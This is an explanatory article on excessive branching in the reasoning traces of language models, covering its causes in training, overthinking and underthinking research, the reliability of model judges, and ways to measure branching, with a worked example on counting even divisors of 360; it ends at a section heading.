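# Excessive branching in the reasoning of language models: causes, measurement and effect on accuracy

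## What is excessive branching in a reasoning trace?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. Excessive branching occurs when the model keeps proposing new approaches to the problem in that working without following them through or checking them. Most of what researchers know about it comes from mathematics problems, science questions and logic puzzles, and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

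Language models write one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time, choosing each one based on all the text before it, including their own output. Every later step can therefore use any intermediate result already written down. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of this to 2022, when researchers found that models did better on mathematical problems if the prompt included worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. This intermediate text is usually called chain of thought, and the full text of reasoning for one problem is called a trace. Traces have since grown long. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured an average of 8,281 tokens of thinking per answer across six models and four groups of benchmarks.

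### How models came to reason at length

The first widely known reasoning model was o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1 learned in training to "try a different approach when the current one isn't working". OpenAI was therefore promoting changes of course as a strength before anyone treated them as a fault. Outsiders could not study this behaviour closely because users saw o1's answer and a count of its thinking tokens, but not the thinking (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). That changed in January 2025, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights and readable traces. Some closed models still show only summaries of their reasoning, so *TsuGO* (2026), a study of how models search for moves in the board game Go, analysed those summaries instead of full traces. This limited access is a large part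 of why the evidence comes mostly from open-weight models.

Two kinds of training matter for what follows. One is reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a nearly pure case, a sister model called R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a simple rule checked each final answer. (A second reward covered formatting.) The training algorithm then scored each attempt against its group:

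advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. The advantage depends only on the rewards, so a correct attempt that abandoned nine ideas along the way gets the same +1.7 as one that went straight to the answer. With this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer and came to include checking, reflection and the exploration of alternative approaches, none of which DeepSeek-AI had explicitly taught.

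The other kind is supervised fine-tuning on traces, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's traces token by token. DeepSeek-AI used about 800,000 samples to fine-tune smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, and the resulting "R1-Distill" models are used in many experiments on branching. The student copies everything in the trace, including dead ends, so it may also pick up the teacher's style of search. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as alternative teachers. Many developers use both methods, and a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe.

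### Reading one text as a tree

A reasoning trace is a single sequence of text, but "branching" refers to how its steps depend on one another, whatever order they appear in. Zeng and colleagues represent these dependencies as a tree. The root is the problem statement, every other node is a partial solution, and an edge joins two nodes when the second depends on the first. The trace is then a record of visits to the nodes. Some moves go from a node to its child, as when the model calculates something further. Others jump back to an earlier node, to check its result or start again from it.

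One of their examples is the puzzle of making 24 from 3, 11, 11 and 12, using each number once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini Beta each followed a single path: 11/11 is 1, 3 − 1 is 2, and 2 × 12 is 24. Grok checked the result and Claude did not. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer after trying other combinations, including ones that came to 31 and 26. Its trace therefore has several paths, and each path that starts from an alternative idea is a branch.

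Researchers also build systems that search such a tree explicitly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one method, Tree-of-Thoughts, in which the model generates a few candidate next steps, an evaluator scores each partial solution, and a search algorithm selects which to extend and which to discard. A reasoning model proposes, judges and discards steps without an external evaluator or search algorithm, and the discarded attempts stay in the text it generates.

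### Four types of step

To say how a trace branches, one has to label its steps. Li, Xi and colleagues sort them into four types, which are convenient for describing other studies too:

- Propose: the model explores a new idea, sets up a hypothesis or suggests an alternative path.
- Deduce: it carries out a calculation or draws a direct inference from what it has just established or assumed.
- Verify: it pauses to check a result, a condition or the sense of the current path, without giving the path up.
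- Backtrack: it recognises an error or a dead end, rejects the current branch and returns to an earlier point or prepares to start over.

Proposing is hard to tell apart from deducing, since a model can phrase almost anything as a suggestion. Under their rule, a step counts as deduction if it makes progress, such as by solving an equation that the previous step set up, and as a proposal if it turns to a new angle. Proposals are typically marked by phrases like "perhaps", "alternatively" and "another way".

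### Two traces for one problem

The two traces below, invented for illustration, address the question of how many divisors of 360 are even, given that 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5. The answer is 18. The first trace follows a single line of deduction.

| Step | Text | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An even divisor contains one, two or three 2s: three choices. | Deduce |
| 2 | It contains zero, one or two 3s: three choices. | Deduce |
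| 3 | It contains the 5 or it doesn't: two choices. | Deduce |
| 4 | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. | Deduce |

The second branches.

| Step | Text | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perhaps I could list every divisor and pick out the even ones. | Propose |
| 2 | Alternatively, count all the divisors and subtract the odd ones. | Propose |
| 3 | In total there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors. | Deduce |
| 4 | Another way: pair each divisor d with 360/d. | Propose |
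| 5 | Or perhaps exactly half of the 24 are even. | Propose |
| 6 | Half of 24 is 12, so the answer would be 12. | Deduce |
| 7 | Test the halving rule on 20. Its divisors are 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 and 20, and four of those six are even. | Verify |
| 8 | So the rule is false. Drop it and go back to the factors of 360. | Backtrack |
| 9 | What if I build the even divisors directly, with at least one 2 in each? | Propose |
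| 10 | That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. | Deduce |

Half of the steps in the second trace are proposals. The model does nothing with those in steps 1 and 4. Abandoning the one in step 2 is a greater loss, because by step 3 the model is one calculation from the answer: there are 3 × 2 = 6 odd divisors, and 24 − 6 = 18. That branch was viable, meaning that it could still lead to a correct solution. The tree also places the guess in step 5 below step 3, because the guess uses the total of 24. The text obscures this link by putting an unrelated proposal between the two steps.

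Real traces can look worse. Li, Xi and colleagues print an excerpt from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that was trying to find the point where a parabola meets a rotated copy of itself. The excerpt opens with four proposals in a row, including solving numerically and looking for a point that the rotation leaves in place. The model pursues none of them before it turns to the geometry.

Excessive branching is distinct from length. A model that carried out step 1 by testing all 24 divisors one by one would write a longer trace than the one above but would hardly branch. In real data, too, when Li, Xi and colleagues selected DeepSeek-R1's longest traces and, separately, those that branched most, the two sets overlapped very little.

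Repetition is different again, because it lengthens a trace without adding a new idea. This would have happened if the model had worked out the total of 24 a second time after step 6. Repeats can be hard to spot. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on a logic puzzle and found that step 88 derived what step 68 had already established, in completely different words. The instructions for annotators in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a study of models that reason towards explanations, accordingly exclude rephrasings of the same explanation from the count of branching moments. They also exclude alternatives that the model mentions briefly and rejects at once. The second exclusion suits a study of genuine exploration, but it would remove some of the steps that make branching excessive, so counts from different studies may not measure the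 same thing.

A model should sometimes change its approach. Steps 7 and 8 above are an example, because further work could not have rescued the halving rule. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) treats a little self-correction as part of healthy reasoning and identifies only revisions that recur and cluster late in a trace as a concern. Whether a switch is good depends on the state of the branch that the model leaves. In the logic puzzle that Li, Wang and colleagues analysed, the model had split the problem into two cases. At step 86 it mistakenly abandoned one case that could still have led to the solution. At step 113 it correctly left the other, which it had just ruled out. Both steps contain a typical switching word.

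The more exploratory style can work better. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that starting a model's reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently triggered backtracking, and that the responses became considerably longer, with more checking and better results in mathematics. Branching is therefore excessive only when a model proposes too many alternatives that it never works on. This is a matter of degree, and one such proposal in a hundred steps is not excessive.

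### How studies score the answers

Three benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions, recur in this research. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for high-school students with 30 problems in each year's set, all with numerical answers. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty and is much easier. DeepSeek-AI reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 97.3% on MATH500. When a score is already that high, a change in reasoning style can raise it only slightly. GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology with four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%.

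Because a model chooses its tokens partly at random, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers therefore sample several traces per question and average. If pᵢ is 1 when the i-th of k responses is correct and 0 when it is wrong, then

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

and the benchmark score is the mean of this over all questions. DeepSeek-AI used 64 responses per question for AIME and GPQA and 16 for MATH500. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) used 8 throughout, and the choice of k matters most on AIME, where a single question is worth 3.3 percentage points. For one distilled version of R1, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives a spread of 4.8 points around the mean on AIME 2024 and only 0.3 on MATH500. Averaging over many samples tames this. When Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is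 All You Need*, repeated a whole 64-sample measurement on AIME 2024 with four distilled models, no score moved by more than 1.4 points. It does not cure everything, since merely moving the correct option to another position on GPQA Diamond mostly shifted scores by more than 5 points. A claim that less branching gains two points on AIME means very little if it rests on a handful of runs.

Studies also limit the length of the response with a token budget, commonly 32,768 tokens. A trace that reaches the limit stops there, usually without an answer, in which case it scores zero.

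The branching trace above reached 18, as the direct one did, so its extra proposals only added tokens, which means more money and waiting time for whoever runs the model. On a harder problem, the model might never return to the viable branch it left, be misled by its failed attempts, or run out of budget before finishing any branch. Some evidence from programming suggests that branching mostly adds tokens and has little effect on accuracy. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), an instruction to develop several approaches and implement the best one multiplied reasoning tokens by between 2.4 and 7.4 across six open models, while the success rate fell only from 96.5% to 95.2%. But those models were branching on request, on tasks they nearly always solved. The question is whether unprompted branching, on problems near the limit of a model's ability, causes wrong answers or only adds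 tokens on the way to the same answers.

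## Is it overthinking, underthinking or both?

Researchers first described the waste in long reasoning as overthinking in a December 2024 paper, then as underthinking in another paper a month later. Although the names sound like opposites, the papers describe different parts of what can go wrong when a model keeps branching. Twelve people, most of them at Tencent AI Lab, worked on both papers, and both mainly examine the same two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's early reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview.

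### Too many solutions to easy problems

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked models to add 2 and 3. QwQ gave the answer within 39 tokens, then produced 12 more solutions, all of which reached 5, for a total of 901 tokens. It counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals, and considered modular arithmetic.

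Chen and colleagues define a solution as any part of the response that explicitly contains an answer. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional language model, to divide responses into solutions. The responses were to problems from ASDIV (elementary school mathematics), GSM8K (word problems that a middle-school student should be able to solve) and MATH500. The first solution was already correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer anywhere, and it generally took up less than 60% of the response's tokens.

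They proposed two measures of the waste:

outcome efficiency = average of (tokens up to the first correct answer / all tokens in the response)

process efficiency = average of (tokens in solutions that use a new strategy / all tokens in the response)

Outcome efficiency is zero for a response without a correct answer, while process efficiency does not depend on correctness. For the sum of 2 and 3, outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%. GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies, and the first solutions in each group total 323 tokens, so process efficiency is 323/901, or 35.8%. On the test sets, the two reasoning models had outcome efficiencies between 42% and 52% and process efficiencies between 62% and 71%.

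Outcome efficiency counts every wrong response as zero, so a low score can reflect wrong answers as well as wasted tokens. QwQ scored 38.4% on AIME 2024, lower than on any of the easier sets, but it solved only 46.7% of the problems. Dividing 38.4 by 46.7 suggests that when QwQ did find a correct answer, roughly 82% of the tokens came before it. The same division gives 43% on ASDIV and 56% on MATH500. These figures are approximate because a response can contain a correct solution and still end with a wrong answer. They suggest that the tokens QwQ generated after a correct answer were a large share of its output on easy problems and a small share on hard ones, so overthinking in this sense can't explain much of QwQ's results on AIME.

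### Too little work on each idea

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied hard problems instead, especially the wrong answers. On AIME 2024, wrong responses from reasoning models averaged 225% more tokens than correct ones and 418% more switches between thoughts, so they also had more switches per token. Two conventional models showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong answers.

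Chen and colleagues found that QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 produced more solutions on the easier levels of MATH500 than on the harder ones (3.7 against 3.0 for QwQ, and 4.6 against 3.9 for DeepSeek-R1). Wang and colleagues found that the number of thoughts on MATH500 rises with difficulty. Both findings can be true because a thought, unlike a solution, doesn't have to contain an answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, QwQ went through 25 thoughts within a single solution. Models answer easy problems repeatedly, whereas on hard ones they keep changing their approach before they have an answer.

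Frequent switching in wrong responses has two possible explanations. The model may have found a promising idea but abandoned it too early, which Wang and colleagues call underthinking. Or it may not have understood the problem and tried one useless idea after another, in which case persisting with any of them wouldn't have helped. To distinguish between these explanations, Wang and colleagues had to determine whether the abandoned ideas could have succeeded.

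They first read QwQ's responses and collected expressions that signal a change of direction, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find these expressions in every response and classify each one as a real change of thought or just a habit of style. Only the real changes counted as boundaries between thoughts.

Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, then acted as judges. Each received the problem, a single thought and the correct answer, with instructions to follow the thought through to the end if it could lead to that answer and otherwise to return "None". Each judge also rated its confidence that it could solve the problem from that thought, with 2 as the top score. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave a 2, so a "correct thought" in this study is a branch that a judge considered viable.

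The underthinking score uses only wrong responses:

underthinking score = average of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / all tokens in the response)

If a response has no correct thought, the fraction is set to 1 and the response adds nothing to the score. In the example with 25 thoughts, the problem has two equations that resemble those of ellipses. QwQ recognised this in its first thought, which ended at token 411, and the judges considered the idea sufficient. QwQ then wrote about 7,270 more tokens on other approaches and finished with a guess, so the score is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946.

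The averages below are percentages. MATH500-Hard is the hardest of the five levels of MATH500, and R1-Preview is an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Underthinking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500-Hard | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3 | 58.2 |
| MATH500-Hard | DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 83.6 | 61.5 |
| MATH500-Hard | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5 | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6 | 48.3 |
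| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 46.7 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 | 37.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the most accurate model on all three sets, but it has the highest underthinking score on two of them and the lowest on the third, AIME. Wang and colleagues suggest that its reasoning may suit AIME better. The low score may also be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 solved 73.3% of the 30 AIME problems, which leaves only eight wrong answers to score, so one or two unusual traces could change the result a lot.

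The score also doesn't measure how much a model branches. A model that leaves a viable idea at token 411 and then spends the next 7,270 tokens on one wrong approach also scores 0.946, though it switched only once. *SmartSwitch* (2025) comes closer to measuring haste because it applies a threshold of 100 tokens. With that threshold, it also found underthinking more often on harder MATH500 problems and in wrong answers.

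### Do most wrong answers contain a right idea?

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* reports that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. If that is right, most failures on these problems occurred because the model didn't persist with a correct thought. The result depends on the judges used to decide which thoughts were correct, though, and Wang and colleagues published a check of how reliable those judges are.

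To check the judges, they took the final thought from each of QwQ's responses to 90 AIME problems and labelled it correct if the response was right and incorrect otherwise. They then shortened the 35 correct thoughts so that these and the 55 incorrect ones both averaged about 278 tokens. The judges classified 82.9% of the correct thoughts and 81.8% of the incorrect thoughts properly, which means they accepted 10 of the 55 incorrect thoughts.

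An error rate of 18% is tolerable for a single thought. But the 70% figure counts a response if the judges accept any of its thoughts, and a long trace gives them many chances to make a mistake. Take a trace of 25 thoughts, all of them bad, and assume that the errors are independent and that the same rate applies throughout:

chance of at least one false acceptance = 1 − 0.818²⁵ ≈ 0.99

With six bad thoughts, the chance that the judges accept at least one is already 70%. The sample of 55 is small, so the true error rate could easily be nearer 10%, but even then the chance for 25 bad thoughts is 93%. False acceptances also inflate the underthinking score. If a trace contains 25 bad thoughts of equal length and the error rate is 18%, the first false acceptance comes after five or six thoughts on average. The expected score is then about 0.78, higher than any in the table, even though the trace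 contains no viable idea. Wang and colleagues also report that in more than half of the wrong responses, over 10% of the thoughts were correct. Judges who accept 18% of bad thoughts could also produce that result.

Either assumption could be wrong. The judge's errors probably cluster by problem, because a judge that has the correct answer may accept nearly every thought on one problem and none on another. False acceptances would then affect fewer problems than the calculation implies. The 18% rate may also not apply to early thoughts. A final thought usually states an answer, which the judge can compare with the correct one, whereas an early thought may state nothing that could be wrong. A capable judge might then supply the missing solution itself and credit the thought for it, which would raise the rate. On the other hand, some of the 55 "incorrect" thoughts may have been sound ideas in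 which QwQ made an arithmetic error, and accepting those would not really be a mistake.

So the 70% figure isn't a usable estimate of how often wrong answers contain a viable idea, and the size of the underthinking scores means little. Comparisons between models are also unreliable, since a model that writes more thoughts gives the judges more opportunities to err. The counts of tokens and switches are unaffected because they didn't depend on the judges. The calculation also doesn't show that viable ideas were absent, because imperfect judges would report a high figure whether most wrong traces contained one or hardly any did.

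Other studies test what the model can do from a given point in its reasoning, rather than relying on a judge. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) took wrong responses from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small open-weight model, and used repeated sampling to estimate how often the model would answer correctly if it stopped reasoning at each of several points. A fair number of these responses included a point with a high estimated chance of success. Using the best point in each response favours lucky estimates, but a high estimate from repeated samples is harder to get by luck than a single positive verdict from a judge.

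In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the model finish the thought that it abandoned. They define underthinking by comparing two continuations after a promising thought, one in which the model completes the thought and one in which it switches to another. To produce the first, they give the model the question and the thought, and sharply lower the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "however" until it answers. The thought counts as promising only if that answer is correct. They also report that the first correct thought often came early, both for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH500 and for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024.

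This test is more direct evidence than a judge's opinion, because the model under study has to solve the problem itself. It is still not conclusive, because the distilled model solves 82% of MATH500 anyway and would often succeed from a useless thought by solving the problem afresh. The test is more informative on problems that the model usually fails. Together, these studies make it likely that models abandon viable ideas in some wrong traces, but they don't establish in what share.

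### Following the answers through a trace

In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) revisited overthinking with TRACE, a tool that shows how a model moves between answers. The paper appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026. One of its test questions asks for the date 3,674 days after 26 February 1068, which is 19 March 1078.

TRACE starts by having Gemini 2.5 Pro divide the trace into sub-thoughts, each of which must make sense by itself, form a complete step and state an answer. Gemini also labels whether each sub-thought confirms the previous one, corrects it, goes back to an earlier one or tries another method. From these labels, Zhang and colleagues draw a graph whose nodes are distinct answers and whose edges are moves from one answer to another. If a model gets one date and checks it three times, the graph has a single node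 with three loops, while five different dates would give it five nodes. Zhang and colleagues then combine the graphs for similar questions with the same number of distinct answers, and remove the rare nodes and edges.

Zhang and colleagues found two patterns among four large open-weight models, which appear once a trace contains at least three distinct answers. In the Explorer pattern, the correct answer may appear at almost any node, and the model keeps trying alternatives after finding it. Only the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did this. The other three models (Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B) followed the Late Landing pattern, in which early answers are rarely correct, the last one usually is, and the model then checks it repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues regard the patterns as properties of the models rather than of the questions, but with only one Explorer model, it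 is hard to say what that pattern depends on.

They then define overthinking by what further reasoning achieves:

return = change in accuracy / change in the number of sub-thoughts

Overthinking begins when the return from further reasoning drops below a chosen threshold. This was measured by cutting traces off after each sub-thought and having the model answer from what it had written so far. On the day-counting questions, Qwen3-235B-A22B, the Explorer, reached an accuracy of 63.25% after eight sub-thoughts, 62.05% after nine and only 52.87% when its reasoning was not cut off. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-32B, the Late Landing model, were 84.76%, 85.06% and 83.84%. Continuing past eight sub-thoughts therefore lowered the Explorer's accuracy by about ten points and hardly changed the Late Landing model's.

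This definition improves on counting tokens because it allows for long reasoning that is still useful. But Zhang and colleagues chose a different threshold for each model after seeing its curve, and the curve is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show whether a particular trace has stopped making progress. They also tested a rule that doesn't require the correct answers, which stops the model once it has confirmed the same answer twice in a row. This halved the reasoning length for both models. Qwen3-235B-A22B kept an accuracy of 62.23%, but Qwen3-32B fell to 68.90%, about 15 points below its normal score. Requiring three confirmations brought it back up to 80.18%, so some of Qwen3-32B's seemingly needless checking was useful.

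TRACE also misses proposals that the model drops at once, which are the central pattern in excessive branching. Each sub-thought has to state an answer, so ten such proposals would become part of the next stretch that reaches one, and the graph would look the same without them.

### Three kinds of branching

Researchers don't use the two terms consistently. Wang's group called premature switching underthinking, but the survey by Hu and colleagues classifies it as overthinking, as a failure in the stage where a model generates hypotheses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses "underthinking" for reasoning that is abnormally short or missing, which doesn't fit a trace of 7,681 tokens. It is clearer to classify each switch by what the model had achieved by that point. The examples below come from the problem of counting the even divisors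 of 360.

| Kind of branching | What the model has when it switches | Example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | Proposals that it has not developed | It suggests pairing each divisor d with 360/d and drops the idea at once | No settled name |
| Away from a viable idea | A partly developed branch that could still succeed | It finds that there are 24 divisors in all, but doesn't go on to subtract the odd ones | Underthinking |
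| After a correct answer | A correct answer | It reaches 18 and then starts on another method | Overthinking |

Leaving a failed branch, such as the false halving rule, belongs in none of these rows. The boundary between the first two rows is a matter of degree, because a good enough solver could make almost any sensible proposal succeed. The table therefore uses the model's progress as a criterion. A judge's verdict on a thought is least reliable near this boundary.

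One trace can contain all three, though the mix changes with difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles and checked every solution in their traces with simulators instead of a model judge. On simple puzzles, the models often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately complex puzzles, they tried wrong solutions first and found the correct one late. On the hardest puzzles, they never found it and often stayed fixed on an early wrong solution for the rest of their budget, which is, if anything, too little branching.

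The effects also differ. Branching before any answer uses up tokens and may exhaust the budget before the model has developed any idea. Li and colleagues found in *ARBOR* that abandoning a viable idea mostly wastes tokens if the branch is unfinished, but can lose the correct answer if the model has already reached a complete, correct solution.

Models often continue reasoning after they reach an answer. Across five models and five benchmarks, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. That figure includes cases where the final answer was wrong, and it counts plain checking as well as new approaches. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the correct answer and let it continue four times from each. All four continuations kept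 the answer at 348 of these points, and two or more lost it at only 13 (3.4%). This is compatible with Qwen3-235B-A22B's ten-point drop on date questions, since the models and tasks are so different. It is also compatible with *ARBOR*, because even rare losses of a correct answer may make up a large part of a model's failures.

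## How is branching measured?

Researchers measure branching in several ways, from counting words such as "alternatively" to building graphs of a model's internal activity. These measures can give very different results for the same trace. The ten-step trace on the even divisors of 360 serves as a test case here because it is short enough to score by hand.

### Counting words

The cheapest method is to search a trace for words that tend to introduce a new idea. Li and colleagues did this in their comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b as teachers. They had about 500,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, with more than 200 steps in the average trace, and having a language model label every step would have cost too much. For each trace they calculated

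keyword share = steps that contain a branching word / all steps

with words such as "perhaps", "another" and "alternatively". In the divisor trace, steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 contain one of these words, so the share is 4/10. The search misses step 9, a proposal that begins with "What if".

Word lists can also overcount, since "perhaps" and "wait" are sometimes only a matter of style. Even when a word marks a real change of direction, the change may be justified, as it was for about half of the switches that keywords flagged in *ARBOR*. A list made for one model may also fail on another. Li and colleagues looked at the tokens that a student model still predicted worst after training. These included "Perhaps", "Another" and "probably" in DeepSeek-R1's traces, and "Thus", "indeed" and "yields", along with "Wait" and "Actually", in gpt-oss-120b's.

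Li and colleagues also tried a measure that ignores wording. For each problem, they subtracted the number of steps in gpt-oss-120b's trace from the number in DeepSeek-R1's, then divided the difference by DeepSeek-R1's number. If DeepSeek-R1 had written the longer of the two divisor traces and gpt-oss-120b the shorter, the result would be (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. This measure counts every extra step as branching, including useful ones such as the check in step 7.

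### Labelling the steps

A language model can classify steps by their meaning. Li and colleagues split traces at line breaks, question marks and full stops, so that each step was roughly a sentence. They then had DeepSeek-V3.2 label each step as one of the four types (propose, deduce, verify or backtrack), given the step before it. The table shows their results for 100 problems that both teachers had solved correctly, next to the scores for the divisor trace.

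| | Divisor trace | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per trace | 10 | 260 | 113 |
| Propose | 50% | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Deduce | 30% | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Verify or backtrack | 20% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Chance that another proposal follows a proposal | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

On average, then, DeepSeek-R1 made about 87 proposals per problem and gpt-oss-120b about 25.

The last row is a transition probability, which adds information about order:

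transition probability = proposals followed directly by another proposal / proposals followed by any step

The divisor trace has five proposals, in steps 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9. Another proposal follows steps 1 and 4, while a deduction follows the other three, so the probability p that a proposal is followed by another is 2/5. A higher p means longer runs of undeveloped ideas. The average run is 1/(1 − p) proposals long, which is 2.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 for gpt-oss-120b.

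Part of that difference arises because DeepSeek-R1 makes more proposals. If the labels in each trace were shuffled, the transition probabilities would equal the overall shares of proposals, about 0.33 and 0.23, which would account for roughly half of the gap between 0.53 and 0.34. The rest of the gap suggests that DeepSeek-R1 also bunches its proposals together more.

A transition probability describes only the next step. In the divisor trace, the model proposes subtracting the odd divisors, makes a deduction, and then immediately drops the idea. The measure still counts the idea as developed because a deduction follows the proposal.

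To check the labels, Li and colleagues had human experts label 200 random steps, and the experts agreed with the model on 92.5% of them. This is reassuring for proposals and deductions, but only 3–5% of steps are checks or reversals, so a typical sample of 200 would contain about six to ten of them, too few to show how well the model recognises those types. Li and colleagues also noticed that labelling models sometimes repeated the previous step's label, so they added a rule against this to the prompt. Any remaining errors of this kind would raise the measured chance of a proposal following a proposal, even if most labels were right. And because the labelling model is given only two steps at a time, it can't distinguish a new idea from one that was tried and rejected a hundred steps earlier.

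### Alternatives and self-corrections

*CEDAR-GRPO* counts alternatives and self-corrections separately, using two rubrics that a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, applied to whole traces. "Branchiness" is the number of times a trace seriously explores competing explanations for the same observation, such as two diagnoses for one set of symptoms. "Backtracking" is the number of times it identifies an error or flaw in its own reasoning and changes direction. Comparing two sound explanations therefore adds only to branchiness. The word "however" adds to neither count when it doesn't introduce an alternative explanation or a correction.

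Branchiness and backtracking can move in opposite directions. When the researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a reward for correct answers alone, the model considered slightly fewer explanations (its average branchiness across ten datasets fell from 1.22 to 1.16) but corrected itself more often (its backtracking rose from 0.69 to 0.93). A combined measure, such as a total count of "wait" and "alternatively", could have hidden the fall in branchiness or even shown a rise in branching.

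The divisor trace scores 1 for backtracking and 0 for branchiness on these rubrics, because trying different solution methods doesn't count as exploring explanations. Under Li and colleagues' labels, half of the trace consists of proposals.

Definitions of backtracking vary less. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on training an efficient reasoning model, counts a step as backtracking only if it acknowledges a failure and then turns to something else. Step 8 of the divisor trace, which rejects the halving rule and returns to the factors of 360, fits all of these definitions. None of them covers the move away from the viable idea in step 2, because the trace contains no statement that the idea is being dropped.

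### Drawing the tree

That loss becomes visible in a tree that places each step under the one it depends on:

- Problem: how many divisors of 360 are even?
  - Step 1: list every divisor
  - Step 2: count all the divisors and subtract the odd ones
    - Step 3: there are 24 in total
      - Step 5: perhaps half of them are even
        - Step 6: the answer would be 12
        - Step 7: the rule fails for 20
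  - Step 4: pair each divisor d with 360/d
  - Step 9: build the even divisors directly
    - Step 10: the answer is 18

Step 8 has no place in the tree because it is a jump from step 7 back to the problem. Four branches start at the top, and two of them have nothing below them. The longest path leads to the wrong answer of 12, while the correct path has only two steps. Subtracting the six odd divisors would have been a second branch under step 3, so the tree shows where the model abandoned a viable idea.

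Drawing such trees by hand is impossible for thousands of traces. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, automated the work with a tool called LCoT2Tree, short for "long chain-of-thought to tree". It has five stages:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, condenses the trace into a numbered sketch of its essential steps, leaving out dead ends and repeated checks.
2. A program cuts the trace into thoughts at expressions such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify".
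3. DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. DeepSeek-V3 compares each thought with the previous one and decides whether it continues, explores, backtracks or verifies.
5. A program builds the tree, using the step numbers from the sketch as depths. If a thought belongs to a later step than the latest node, the program attaches it below that node. Otherwise the program goes back to the most recent node one level above the thought's step and starts a new branch there.

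If the latest node is at step 3 and the next thought works through steps 1, 2 and 3 again, the program returns to the root and attaches a new chain of three nodes. Depth in this tree therefore represents progress through the sketched solution, and a branch may either repeat earlier steps or introduce a new idea.

The second stage still depends on a word list. In the divisor trace, the list for DeepSeek models would match only the "Alternatively" in step 2, so the tool would treat everything from there to the end as one thought. The trace's wording is invented, so this example doesn't show how often the tool fails, but a mistake in the second stage affects every later stage.

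### Predicting wrong answers from the tree

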